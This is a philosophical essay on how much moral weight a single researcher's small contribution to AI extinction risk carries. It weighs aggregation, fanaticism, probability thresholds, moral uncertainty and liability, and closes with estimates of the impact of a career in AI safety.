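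One possible reply is to count how many people would actually die instead of considering the risk each person faces beforehand. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, explains an argument by Frick against this. In Frick's example, a million children will die of a disease unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine fails at random in 1% of cases. The other always prevents the disease, but its side effects will kill 10,000 children who carry a known gene. Either way, 10,000 children die. The first vaccine still seems clearly better, because it gives every child a 99% chance of survival, while the second is certain to kill particular children.

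Even counting the people who would die doesn't help much with extinction because, as Curran points out, a catastrophe usually kills everyone exposed or nobody. If each of 8.3 billion people faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 8,300 of them would almost certainly die, and each of those people, whoever they turned out to be, would have a full complaint of death. A microdoom of extinction risk instead produces 8.3 billion complaints of death, each at a millionth of its usual strength, because it has no outcome in which only 8,300 people die. On a view that doesn't add complaints together, the stakes multiplier disappears from the calculation, whether it is 8.3 billion or 10^24.

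Curran's examples are mostly about whom to help, so the complaints on the other side come from dying patients. In the researcher's case, the only complaint on that side might be her own. Giving up her career would be worse for her than losing 21 minutes of expected life would be for anyone else, so her complaint is stronger in a one-to-one comparison. It would probably still be stronger if she stood to lose only a pay rise, but it is hard to believe that one person may put all of humanity at risk for a pay rise.

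It is better to compare principles, because a principle that lets one contributor do this work would let others do it too. If 10,000 people each added a microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of extinction), everyone alive would face about a 1% risk of death. Someone with 40 years left would lose nearly five months of expected life, a complaint serious enough to weigh against a contributor's having to change jobs.

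Curran uses similar reasoning to answer a serious objection to her view. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would protect them, but it would use up the money needed to treat one dying man. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and governments surely ought to be allowed to choose it, yet a one-to-one comparison of complaints favours the man. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because over many projects it can be confident of saving somebody. A 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a city is a weak justification for one project, but 3,000 independent projects with that chance would have a 95% probability of saving at least one city.

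She does not think this justifies work on reducing extinction risk, because each project changes the probability so little that nobody could run enough of them. Work that adds to the risk may be different if the whole industry is dangerous. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 10% thinks AI developers together are imposing 100,000 microdooms, and people exposed to a 10% chance of being killed have a very strong complaint.

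Curran acknowledges a drawback to grouping acts together. A useless project can count as justified because it belongs to a programme that works well without it. Similarly, a researcher who added almost nothing to the danger could be condemned along with the rest of the industry, because the size of her own probability shift would hardly matter.

Refusing to add up risks also gives strange results when the number of people changes. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a tiny chance of killing somebody. Just as you are about to press it, you learn that it has the same tiny chance of killing a million people. They think you should clearly reconsider. On a view that compares only individual complaints, learning this should make no difference, because nobody's risk need be higher than the original victim's.

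Greaves and MacAskill give different counterexamples, in which a Briton decides whether to fight in the Second World War and other people decide whether to vote, join an important protest, or reduce their carbon footprint. Each of these acts gives any other individual only a tiny expected benefit. In at least some of the cases, the person is clearly required to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

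The examples offer some support, but they can be explained in other ways. A citizen might have a duty to vote, even in a district where the result is certain, because it is unfair to leave the work of democracy to others. Greaves and MacAskill also concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This weakens the comparison with a donor who turns away from dying patients. The difference matters less for the researcher, who usually abandons nobody by declining to add to the risk, so her case is quite similar to the carbon footprint example.

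Each future person may also have less to lose. Heikkinen suggests that coming into existence, if it is a benefit at all, is a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. If so, the larger multipliers consist of moderate benefits multiplied by tiny probabilities, which opponents of aggregation refuse to add up. Heikkinen compares humanity's survival to a foundation that treats minor ailments in a million or more people over hundreds of years, using money that could have saved one person's life now. A whole human life is worth much more than one of those treatments, but the dispute is still over whether many smaller benefits can together outweigh one large one. Heikkinen concludes that people who think the far future matters most will not be able to accommodate anti-aggregation views and should argue against them instead.

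Few people could accept an absolute ban on adding up risks, since it would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified people to save one identified person. According to Heikkinen, Frick avoids this by making the strongest individual complaint only one part of what makes an act right or wrong. On such a view, the total still matters when it is overwhelmingly large. The researcher could not dismiss even the larger multipliers, but she would have to treat them as a separate consideration rather than as the combined complaints of 10^14 people.

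### Blame and unforeseeable effects

Blame depends partly on a person's beliefs and motives, which no multiplier includes. Someone who believed, after careful thought, that her work made AI safer is less to blame than someone who knew her work was dangerous and wanted the bonus, even if each added one microdoom. It is also unsettled whether causing 8,300 expected deaths carries the same blame as killing 8,300 people. The larger multipliers can still matter when judging a person's attitude. A researcher who believes that 10^14 lives depend on her work and carries on for the bonus acts more callously than one who has never considered the question.

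Many people think that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide equally large benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen show that these principles have absurd results when they cover every long-run effect of what we do. That is a reason not to blame the researcher for the loss of all those lives as a harm she has done, even though doing so would explain why she has more to answer for than the billionaire with the yacht.

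The paper's main example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which child one of them conceives that day. The people born as a result change the timing of other people's lives. Some of them will cause fatal car accidents, and others will exist in place of people who would have caused them. Over the centuries, one trip might cause a thousand deaths and prevent a thousand others. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the trip is as bad as losing a thousand lives, which far outweighs the benefit of having milk.

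MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling enchanted dice that will save a life if the result is low and kill someone if it is high. A person who believes in duties not to harm shouldn't roll them for a dollar. By the same reasoning, that person should do as little as possible, perhaps just sit still. The only escape they recommend is to devote one's life to improving the far future, since the intended good might then be large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harm. They think we have to give up some part of the ordinary view of harm and duty.

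A large multiplier makes the problem much worse. Suppose the trip is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With a multiplier of 10^14, that is an expected hundred lives lost or saved. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the trip has an expected net harm equivalent to 50 lives. If we count only people alive now, that figure is about 0.004 lives.

The researcher cannot excuse herself by saying that her contribution was too small to foresee. The philosopher James Lenman holds roughly that we can ignore effects nobody could foresee, but MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line in a sensible place. If "unforeseeable" means "below a certain probability", no single threshold will work, as the example of the button that might kill a million people shows. A one-in-a-million chance may be low enough to ignore when one life is at stake,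 but not when everybody's life is.

A more promising reply is based on how the act changes each person's risk. As far as anyone can tell, driving to the supermarket is as likely to protect any particular person as to harm them. Charlotte Unruh argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) that when an act does not increase anyone's risk, as judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip's harms and benefits can then cancel out. A commenter on the forum post *Mogensen and MacAskill The Paralysis Argument* suspected that most people who believe in these duties would adopt some rule about foreseeable effects on each person.

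MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong. This is a fair challenge, but the cases differ because at some point the ambulance is heading for a particular pedestrian whose risk has become very high, and it drives on. Nobody is ever in that position towards the distant victims of a shopping trip.

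On Unruh's view, the duty not to harm still applies to the researcher, because she raises the risk of death for everyone alive. She does not raise any future person's risk of harm, unless never being born is a harm. It therefore seems reasonable to count the 8.3 billion deaths as harm she might do, with whatever extra weight harm deserves, and the future lives as a good she might prevent. Someone could accept this division and still think the loss of the future is the larger consideration in her choice.

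She might also say that the executives who release the AI system will be responsible for what the system does. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar excuse from an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The dictator will do the killing, and will buy the same weapons from a competitor if the trader refuses. Most people think the trader should refuse anyway. The example is a problem both for the researcher's excuse and for using expected harm to measure blame. If the competitor's sale would have exactly the same consequences, the trader's probability shift is zero, and so is his expected harm. A researcher whose employer could replace her immediately might likewise add no microdooms and still deserve some blame for taking part.

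### Paying for a risk of extinction

Compensation requires somebody to pay and somebody to be paid, and extinction would leave neither, so the threat of a later lawsuit gives an AI developer no reason to prevent extinction. The same problem arises in a milder form with any disaster that would cost more than the developer owns.

To deal with this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, after smaller accidents. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that revealed a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would also have to pay for that risk. A court would then need to put a value on extinction, and the choice of multiplier would greatly affect the award.

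For example, suppose a project adds one microdoom and has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. Only one such project in a hundred will end up in court, so each award has to be a hundred times the expected harm. The table uses $10 million per life, the US figure that Jones used.

| What the multiplier counts | Expected harm of one microdoom | Punitive damages after a smaller accident |
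|---|---|---|
| People alive now | $83 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| Future generations on Earth | $10^15 | $10^17 |
| Space settlement and digital minds | $10^25 | $10^27 |

Hardly any company could pay the amount in the top row, and the one in the middle row equals hundreds of years of the world's economic output. Once an award is larger than everything the developer owns, increasing it further does not make the developer more careful. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risk beforehand, but no insurer could cover $8.3 trillion.

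Under this arrangement, the money would go to the victims of the smaller accident, so most of the people exposed to the risk would receive nothing. Paying everyone alive $10 for their one-in-a-million risk of death would be closer to real compensation. Nobody can pay people who will never be born, so the larger multipliers could only be a reason to deter the risk more strongly, whether through a tax, a ban or the courts.

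A court might have a real choice when the risk is smaller. For a project that adds a thousandth of a microdoom, counting only people alive now would reduce the award to $8.3 billion, which a large AI company might be able to pay. With the multiplier for future generations on Earth, the award would still be $100 trillion.

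## Handling tiny probabilities and doubt between moral views

With a multiplier of 10^24, preventing a billionth of a microdoom would matter as much as saving a billion people from certain death. Few people believe that, even among those who accept every step of the calculation. Doubt about ethics has a similar effect. If someone who is 90% sure that only people alive now count averages across moral views, nearly all of her estimate will come from the other 10%.

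### Fanaticism

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die, and it seems at least permissible to save them instead. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any sure but modest one.

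Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a crueller example. Satan offers to flip a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, a googolplex being 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and he will then return with the same offer. He can return 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. People who maximise expected value accept every time, and almost certainly condemn everyone on Earth to a billion years of torture.

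Rejecting expected value when probabilities are tiny can mean refusing trades that each seem good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems good. But after 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

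There are only three possible responses. You can accept that the last ticket is the best, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. At that point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Or you can hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

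The argument gives the largest multipliers less support than their defenders might want. Recklessness means only that, for any given long shot, some prize is big enough to justify it. It takes about 13,800 of the devil's trades to bring the probability down to one in a million, and by then the prize has grown by a factor of 10^13,800. Going from the present population to 10^24 lives multiplies the stakes by only about 10^14. A person could be reckless in principle and still think that a one-in-a-million chance of 10^24 lives is worth much less than 10^18 lives for certain.

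### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Proposed cut-offs vary widely. According to a forum summary of a Global Priorities Institute paper by Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The researcher could ignore her microdoom under either cut-off. Monton's threshold, according to Kosonen, is 5 × 10^-16. A microdoom is two billion times larger, so the researcher's estimate would stand.

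A threshold also needs a rule about what counts as one outcome. The probability that AI causes extinction this century might be 10%, but the probability that it does so on 4 January 2055, or on any other particular date, is perhaps a few in a million. If we divide the possibilities finely enough, each one falls below the threshold and we can ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas repair this with tail discounting, which means ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. This makes it harder for the researcher to dismiss her microdoom, because whether extinction is ignored depends on where it falls in the ranking, not on how much she adds to its probability. Kosonen argues that extinction doesn't fall in a tail as long as there are real chances of both better and worse outcomes.

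Tail discounting could still shrink the multiplier by removing the unlikely futures in which people fill the galaxy, but Kosonen thinks it would stay large enough to favor reducing extinction risk. She compares malaria nets, which save about 2.5 lives for $10,000, with a $10,000 gift to AI safety that lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten billion in absolute terms. The gift does better if more than 25 billion people can be expected to live after the next hundred years. With a steady population of 11 billion, humanity would need to last only 265 years on average, which it would do even with a constant extinction risk of 30% per century.

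Any sharp threshold gives odd results for probabilities just above and below it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a technician has to choose between a 0.99-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone and a 1.01-in-10,000 chance of killing one person. Under this threshold, she should risk killing everyone, because that probability is small enough to ignore.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for using zero: our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome. That caution is sensible for real contributors, whose microdooms nobody can measure. But the argument is strongest when we don't know whether someone raises or lowers the risk. If we know that she raises it but can't tell whether by 10^-10 or 10^-14, the expected harm with the largest multiplier is between 10^10 and 10^14 lives, and zero is a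 poor summary of that range.

### Bounded value and risk aversion

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how much value any number of lives can have. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of n lives is

n × 10^12 / (n + 10^12)

which never exceeds a trillion. The 8.3 billion people alive now then count for almost their full number. A future of 10^14 lives counts for 990 billion, and one of 10^24 for practically a trillion. The researcher's expected harm is about a million lives in both cases, so the argument about space settlement hardly matters any more.

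Beckstead and Thomas object that this makes the value of what we do depend on things we can't affect. If 10^14 people had already lived good lives in a distant galaxy, the total would be close to the limit before anyone here was counted. On the formula above, the deaths of all 8.3 billion of us would then matter as much as about 800,000 deaths do now, and the researcher's expected harm would be less than one death. It is hard to believe that her judgment of how dangerous her job is should depend on the history of other galaxies.

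Bounded views also recommend long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that earlier generations faked the records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world's value is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If they are false, there is plenty of room for improvement. So on a bounded view, it could be better to help a few people only if the records were faked, which is unlikely, than to help everyone if they are true, which is likely.

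Timidity causes trouble with ordinary probabilities too. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now change it so that winning saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. That seems much better. Change it again, so that winning saves 100,000 people in the 99% case and 998 in the 1% case. After a thousand such changes, winning saves nobody in the 1% case, but the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, and so reject at least one of the changes, even though each one multiplied the lives saved in the 99% case by ten and lowered the number saved in the 1% case by only one.

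Mild risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism, although risk aversion sounds like a more natural remedy. In its usual sense, it means preferring to save ten people for certain over an even chance of saving nine or eleven. If risk aversion means that each extra life counts for less than the one before, it has to be strong enough to put a ceiling on the total, which makes it the same as bounded value.

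The philosopher Lara Buchak instead adjusts the probabilities, so that bad outcomes get extra weight. On her theory, a chance p of gaining something worth u counts as r(p) × u, where r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p², someone who might remove a microdoom has a chance of one in a million that counts as only one in a trillion. With 10^24 lives at stake, her expected benefit falls from 10^18 lives to 10^12. (With a larger prize it would rise again without limit, so this theory doesn't avoid fanaticism either.)

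For a contributor who adds to the risk, the same attitude gives bad outcomes extra weight, so the formula roughly doubles her expected harm, to 2 × 10^18 lives. She could lower that figure only by being risk-seeking about disasters, and it would be strange to want that attitude in someone who builds dangerous technology. Beckstead and Thomas likewise find it especially implausible to be timid about very bad outcomes.

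This difference between adding and removing a microdoom comes from considering only one person's effect. If we apply the same r to the fate of the world, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, a microdoom counts for 1.8 times its usual weight whether someone adds it or removes it. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue for focusing on the fate of the world, because benevolence is fundamentally a wish that the world be better, and a wish to make a difference oneself can conflict with it. That seems right for a person deciding what to do, since if extinction is terrible, she should care about how likely it is rather than how likely she is to cause it.

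Accepting fanaticism also causes a problem. A lottery might have a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would trade any prize they won for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this problem with some lottery, unless it violates an even more obvious principle.

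Infinite outcomes make the problem worse. Given a few modest assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite gain. She might then spend resources that could build a utopia on research into infinite value, and continue even as she becomes more certain that it will fail. The multiplier has the same problem. If she gives any credence to a future with infinitely many good lives, the expected loss from extinction is infinite, and a microdoom and a billionth of a microdoom have the same expected harm. Someone who uses 10^24 has therefore already excluded the largest possibilities, and it is fair to ask why the cutoff belongs there.

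### One person's threshold or everybody's

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively conclude that the argument survives, partly because the probabilities may not be small enough to cause the problem. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The researcher's microdoom is a risk of that size, and society as a whole can change the risk of extinction by much more.

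Individual donors are a harder case. If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in ten billion. (Greaves and MacAskill give the total as $10 billion at this point, which would make it one in a hundred billion.) Their closest everyday example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they admit that this may not be why people do it. More likely, people wear seat belts on short trips because it is a good habit. Over half a million miles, the risk of death adds up to about one in a thousand.

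To apply a threshold to one person's contribution, we can divide the possibilities into three: extinction happens whatever she does, extinction is avoided whatever she does, or the outcome depends on her. If the probability of the third is below the threshold, she ignores it. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and finds it surprisingly hard to state without absurd results.

She gives an example with a threshold just above 2%. One space programme has a 3% chance of letting humanity survive for two billion years and a 2% chance of letting it survive for five billion. Another is the same, except that in half of the cases where the first would give five billion years, it gives only two billion. The second programme is never better and sometimes worse. But the threshold removes the chance of five billion years from both programmes, which leaves the first with a 3% chance of two billion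 years and the second with a 4% chance, so the second is ranked higher.

If the threshold applies to each person separately, people can avoid responsibility for a risk by dividing the work. Suppose a project raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which means 83 million expected deaths, and people may ignore any probability below one in 100,000. If 100 people share the work equally, each adds a risk of one in 10,000 and has to count it. If 10,000 people share it, each adds one in a million (one microdoom) and can ignore it. A company could therefore reduce its project's counted harm to zero by hiring more staff, even though the total risk would be the same.

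This problem depends on the size of the threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. Monton's is 5 × 10^-16. If everyone in the world shared the project, each person's share would still be more than 2,000 times that threshold. To get below it on her own, the researcher would have to judge each tenth of a second of her 80,000-hour career separately.

Kosonen illustrates the problem with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to use. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would probably have prevented it. Her solution, Collective Difference-Making, is that people should consider whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. If that is right, the donor can't ignore her one-in-ten-billion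 chance. If it is wrong, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid, which makes it implausible. Kosonen concludes that, either way, small probabilities do not defeat the case for protecting the far future.

A commenter on the Global Priorities Institute summary asked why a utilitarian should care about a probability she can't control, since she compares the results of her own options and what everybody could do together isn't one of them. This is a good objection to a utilitarian who ignores small probabilities, but one who multiplies every probability by its stakes doesn't need the collective test. Non-utilitarians have more ways to justify the test. Kosonen suggests that a group can have reasons to act which give each member a reason to do her part, or that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone accepted them.

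The individual chances also have to add up to a substantial one. If a googolplex of people each paid the same stranger, who promised to reward them by magic, the chance that any of them would benefit would still be tiny, because it would depend on whether the stranger had magical powers. Similarly, individual contributions to AI risk can't add up to more than the probability that such an AI is possible. But many experts put the total risk at several per cent or more, so this limit hardly helps the researcher.

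It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, future generations, and intelligent aliens with asteroids of their own. The question is easier to answer for a contributor than for a donor, because the people who work on the same dangerous technology are an obvious group.

Counting everyone together settles whether the researcher may ignore her microdoom, but it doesn't make her responsible for the group's whole effect. If we attributed all 83 million expected deaths to each of the project's 10,000 people, the total would be 830 billion, a hundred times the number of people alive. Her own probability shift still accounts for 8,300 expected deaths, and 10,000 shares of that size add up to the correct total of 83 million.

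### When one moral view swamps the rest

Suppose the researcher has 10% credence in the total view, on which extinction would cost 10^24 lives (the usual figure for a future that may include space settlement). She has 90% credence in a person-affecting view, on which it would cost 8.3 billion. If she treats doubt about ethics like any other doubt, she averages the two:

0.1 × 10^24 + 0.9 × 8.3 × 10^9 ≈ 10^23

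Her expected harm is 10^17 lives. The view she thinks nine times as likely contributes about 7,500 of them. For the two views to contribute equally, her credence in the total view would have to be less than one in a hundred trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of result needs only a few assumptions. Suppose that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the researcher does too, and that she never goes against a ranking that all the theories share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utilities are a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If even one theory's utilities have no upper limit, the sum has none either. So someone who is nearly certain that value is bounded must still act recklessly because of the slight chance that it isn't. Beckstead and Thomas think we could reasonably take this as an objection to using expected utility to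 handle moral doubt.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To calculate 10^23, we had to assume that losing a life is equally bad on both views. Without some assumption of this kind, the two views have no common unit, so averaging them is meaningless. This one is natural because both views count the death of someone alive now as a loss. Someone could object that a person-affecting view makes harm to actual people far more serious. But no ordinary adjustment would stop the total view from dominating, because a death would have to be about 13 trillion times as bad on the person-affecting view as on the total view.

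Greaves and Ord studied this problem in population ethics and showed that, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value across moral views pushes people towards the choices that are best on the total view and critical-level views, even if they think those views unlikely. This happens because the stakes on these views grow in proportion to the number of lives, while on many rival views they grow more slowly or not at all.

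Averaging across moral views by credence needn't make extinction look worse. Suppose future lives have a wellbeing of 60, and the researcher gives 5% credence to the total view, 40% to a view with a critical level of 70 and the rest to a person-affecting view. Each extra life is worth 60 points on the total view, −10 on the critical-level view and 0 on the person-affecting view, so its average value is 0.05 × 60 − 0.4 × 10, or −1 point. Across 10^24 lives, that loss far outweighs the 8.3 billion deaths, so on this average she should welcome extinction. People who are willing to let the total view dominate at 10% credence may be less willing to accept this result.

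### Other ways to handle moral doubt

In the simple case of 10% and 90%, adding a microdoom with no benefits is wrong on both views, so the researcher can turn down the work without averaging anything. She needs a method when the views conflict. Suppose she has three options. She can do nothing, or she can join a risky project that adds one microdoom now and removes two from a danger two centuries away. The third option is a safety project that removes half a microdoom from the later danger but uses money that would have saved 83 people now.

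| Option | Total view (10%) | Person-affecting view (90%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky project | 10^18 lives gained | 8,300 lives lost | 10^17 lives gained |
| Safety project | 5 × 10^17 lives gained | 83 lives lost | 5 × 10^16 lives gained |

Averaging favours the risky project. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a simpler method, which is to act on the theory one finds most credible. The researcher would then follow the person-affecting view and decline the project. Her multiplier would be 8.3 billion, as though she had no doubts. This method needs no common scale, but its result depends on how we count theories. If she divided her 90% equally among ten versions of the person-affecting view, each would have 9%, and the total view would become the most credible to her. Her multiplier would jump to 10^24, although she would be just as sceptical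 about future lives as before.

Normalisation puts the theories on an artificial common scale. In one simple form, the best available option on each theory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On the total view, declining scores 0, the safety project 0.5 and the risky project 1. On the person-affecting view, they score 1, 0.99 and 0. Weighting the scores by credence gives 0.9 for declining, 0.941 for the safety project and 0.1 for the risky one, so she should choose the safety project. The total view influences the result here but can't dominate it, however many lives are at stake.

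But the scores depend on which other options are available. Suppose the researcher could also join a project that would take as many present lives as the risky one but have a net benefit of a thousand microdooms later. On the total view, this project would score 1 and the safety project's score would drop to 0.0005. Declining would then beat the safety project overall, by 0.9 to 0.891. The new project would score only 0.1 overall, so adding an option she would not choose would change her decision.

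Bostrom and Ord have proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. The person-affecting delegates have 90 of the 100 seats, so they would win every majority vote. To give the ten total-view delegates some bargaining power, suppose that if the two sides can't agree, they draw lots, and each side's chance of deciding equals its share of the seats. The total-view delegates would then have a 10% chance of getting the risky project, and that chance would be worth 10^17 lives to them. The person-affecting delegates would face an expected loss of 830 lives. Both sides do better by agreeing on the safety project, which gains 5 × 10^17 lives on the total view and loses only 83 on the person-affecting view.

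The parliament's main attraction is that neither side needs to know how the lives it counts compare with those the other side counts. But the outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail, and no fallback is obviously right. The extra project would cause trouble here too, because the total-view delegates would value a 10% chance of removing a thousand microdooms more than the safety project, so they would refuse the compromise.

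### Choosing under doubt and assigning blame

Averaging is a reasonable way to choose an action when the theories' stakes are of roughly similar size and there is a good case for a common scale. If one view puts the loss at 8 billion lives and another at 40 billion, ignoring the difference would waste information. When the figures differ by fourteen orders of magnitude, the larger one determines the average, and the parliament or normalisation seems a better guide. Both let the researcher give some weight to future generations without treating 8,300 expected deaths as negligible. But if the total view is true and the numbers are right, these compromises give up an enormous amount of good.

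Blame is different because the decision is over. She caused an expected loss of 10^18 lives if the total view is true and 8,300 expected deaths if the person-affecting view is true, so an average of 10^17 lives doesn't describe what she did on either view. Normalisation and the parliament don't help, because they rank options without measuring how bad any one of them was. The most credible theory gives a definite account of the harm, but judging her by the theory she finds most credible would let her reduce her blame by adopting a convenient one.

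Some philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson, may deny that there are any interesting rules about how to act under moral doubt. On that view, the researcher's credences would not excuse her if she had the wrong moral theory. Yet her doubt does seem to affect how careless she was. A foreman who is 90% sure that a building is empty should still check before demolishing it, and we would blame him for going ahead even if nobody was inside. Similarly, a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that losing the future would be a terrible harm, and never gives it a thought, deserves some blame beyond what she deserves for the 8,300 deaths. But ignoring a 10% chance of killing a thousand people isn't a hundred times as callous as ignoring the same chance of killing ten, so there is little reason to multiply that extra blame by 10^24.

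## Working an estimate through and reporting it

Before choosing a method for handling moral doubt, the researcher needs to know what each view implies for her own case. The table below shows her expected harm under four of the main multipliers. It also shows the results if the probability shift is a hundred times smaller or larger.

| What the multiplier counts | Moral assumptions | Empirical assumptions | 0.01 microdooms | 1 microdoom | 100 microdooms |
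|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Only their deaths count | Extinction comes soon and leaves no survivors | 83 | 8,300 | 830,000 |
| Earth, with later risk | Preventing a happy life is a full loss, however late it would begin | Ten billion lives per century, and a 1% extinction risk in each later century | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| Earth, uncorrected | As above | Ten billion lives per century for a million years | 10^6 | 10^8 | 10^10 |
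| Space settlement and digital minds | As above, and small chances of vast futures count in full | Some chance of filling at least the Solar System, and an AI successor's future would be worth nothing | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^20 |

The deaths in the top row belong in every estimate. Presenting them as the whole harm requires assuming that unlived lives don't matter, but simply counting them does not. The other rows leave these deaths out, but including them would add less than 1% to the second row and would not visibly change the last two.

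Going from the top row to the second multiplies the result by 120, and going to the third multiplies it by another 100. A hundredfold disagreement about how much the researcher affects the risk therefore matters about as much as either step. The last step multiplies the result by ten billion, far more than any reasonable dispute about one person's influence could change it.

Two people can also disagree widely about both the stakes and the risk the researcher adds, yet report almost the same number. Someone who counts only people alive now and thinks she adds 100 microdooms gets 830,000 deaths, while someone who uses the uncorrected figure for Earth and thinks she adds 0.01 microdooms gets a million lives.

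Whether the size of the shift affects her decision depends on what she weighs it against. Suppose her work would save 10,000 people alive now by speeding up medicine that would have arrived a little later anyway, so future generations gain nothing. If only people alive now count, she does more good than harm at one microdoom and far more harm than good at 100. In the two bottom rows, the harm is greater at all three sizes, so a dispute about the shift could change her answer only if it were about whether she raises the risk at all.

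### Published estimates for safety researchers

Most published estimates for individuals concern AI safety researchers, who hope to lower the risk. The arithmetic is the same, except that the lives are gained instead of lost.

A forum post from 2023 used three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one safety professional averts. In the linear model, expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, so each new person averts about 10 microdooms. In a model with diminishing returns, the total reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the field's size and reaches 20 percentage points at an ideal size. Under this model, one more career averts 49 microdooms, and doubling the workforce would halve that figure. In the third model, the existing 350 people together cut the risk by ten percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90%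 of the effect. The average is 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31.

The author counted 8,000 present lives per microdoom. At $5,000 per life, which is roughly what the best global health charities spend to save one, averting a microdoom is worth $40 million.

All three models give at least one microdoom per person, but each is based on the assumption that the field cuts, or could cut, the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, the linear model would give 0.1 microdooms.

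A simpler explanation for the difference between 286 and 49 is that the first is an average over people already in the field, while the second is the effect of adding one more. With logarithmic returns and 350 people, the average is about six times the marginal effect, which accounts for the whole difference. A commenter on Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) made the same point about an earlier estimate. If 1,000 people have some chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, so dividing the field's success by its size overstates what a newcomer adds.

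One commenter on the 2023 post valued a microdoom at 10^30 future lives instead of 8,000 present ones, based on the figure of 10^36 future lives in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. That made each second of a median researcher's career worth about 10^22 lives. But 10^36 is the paper's total for a Milky Way full of people, and its main estimate of the expected number of future lives is a trillion times smaller.

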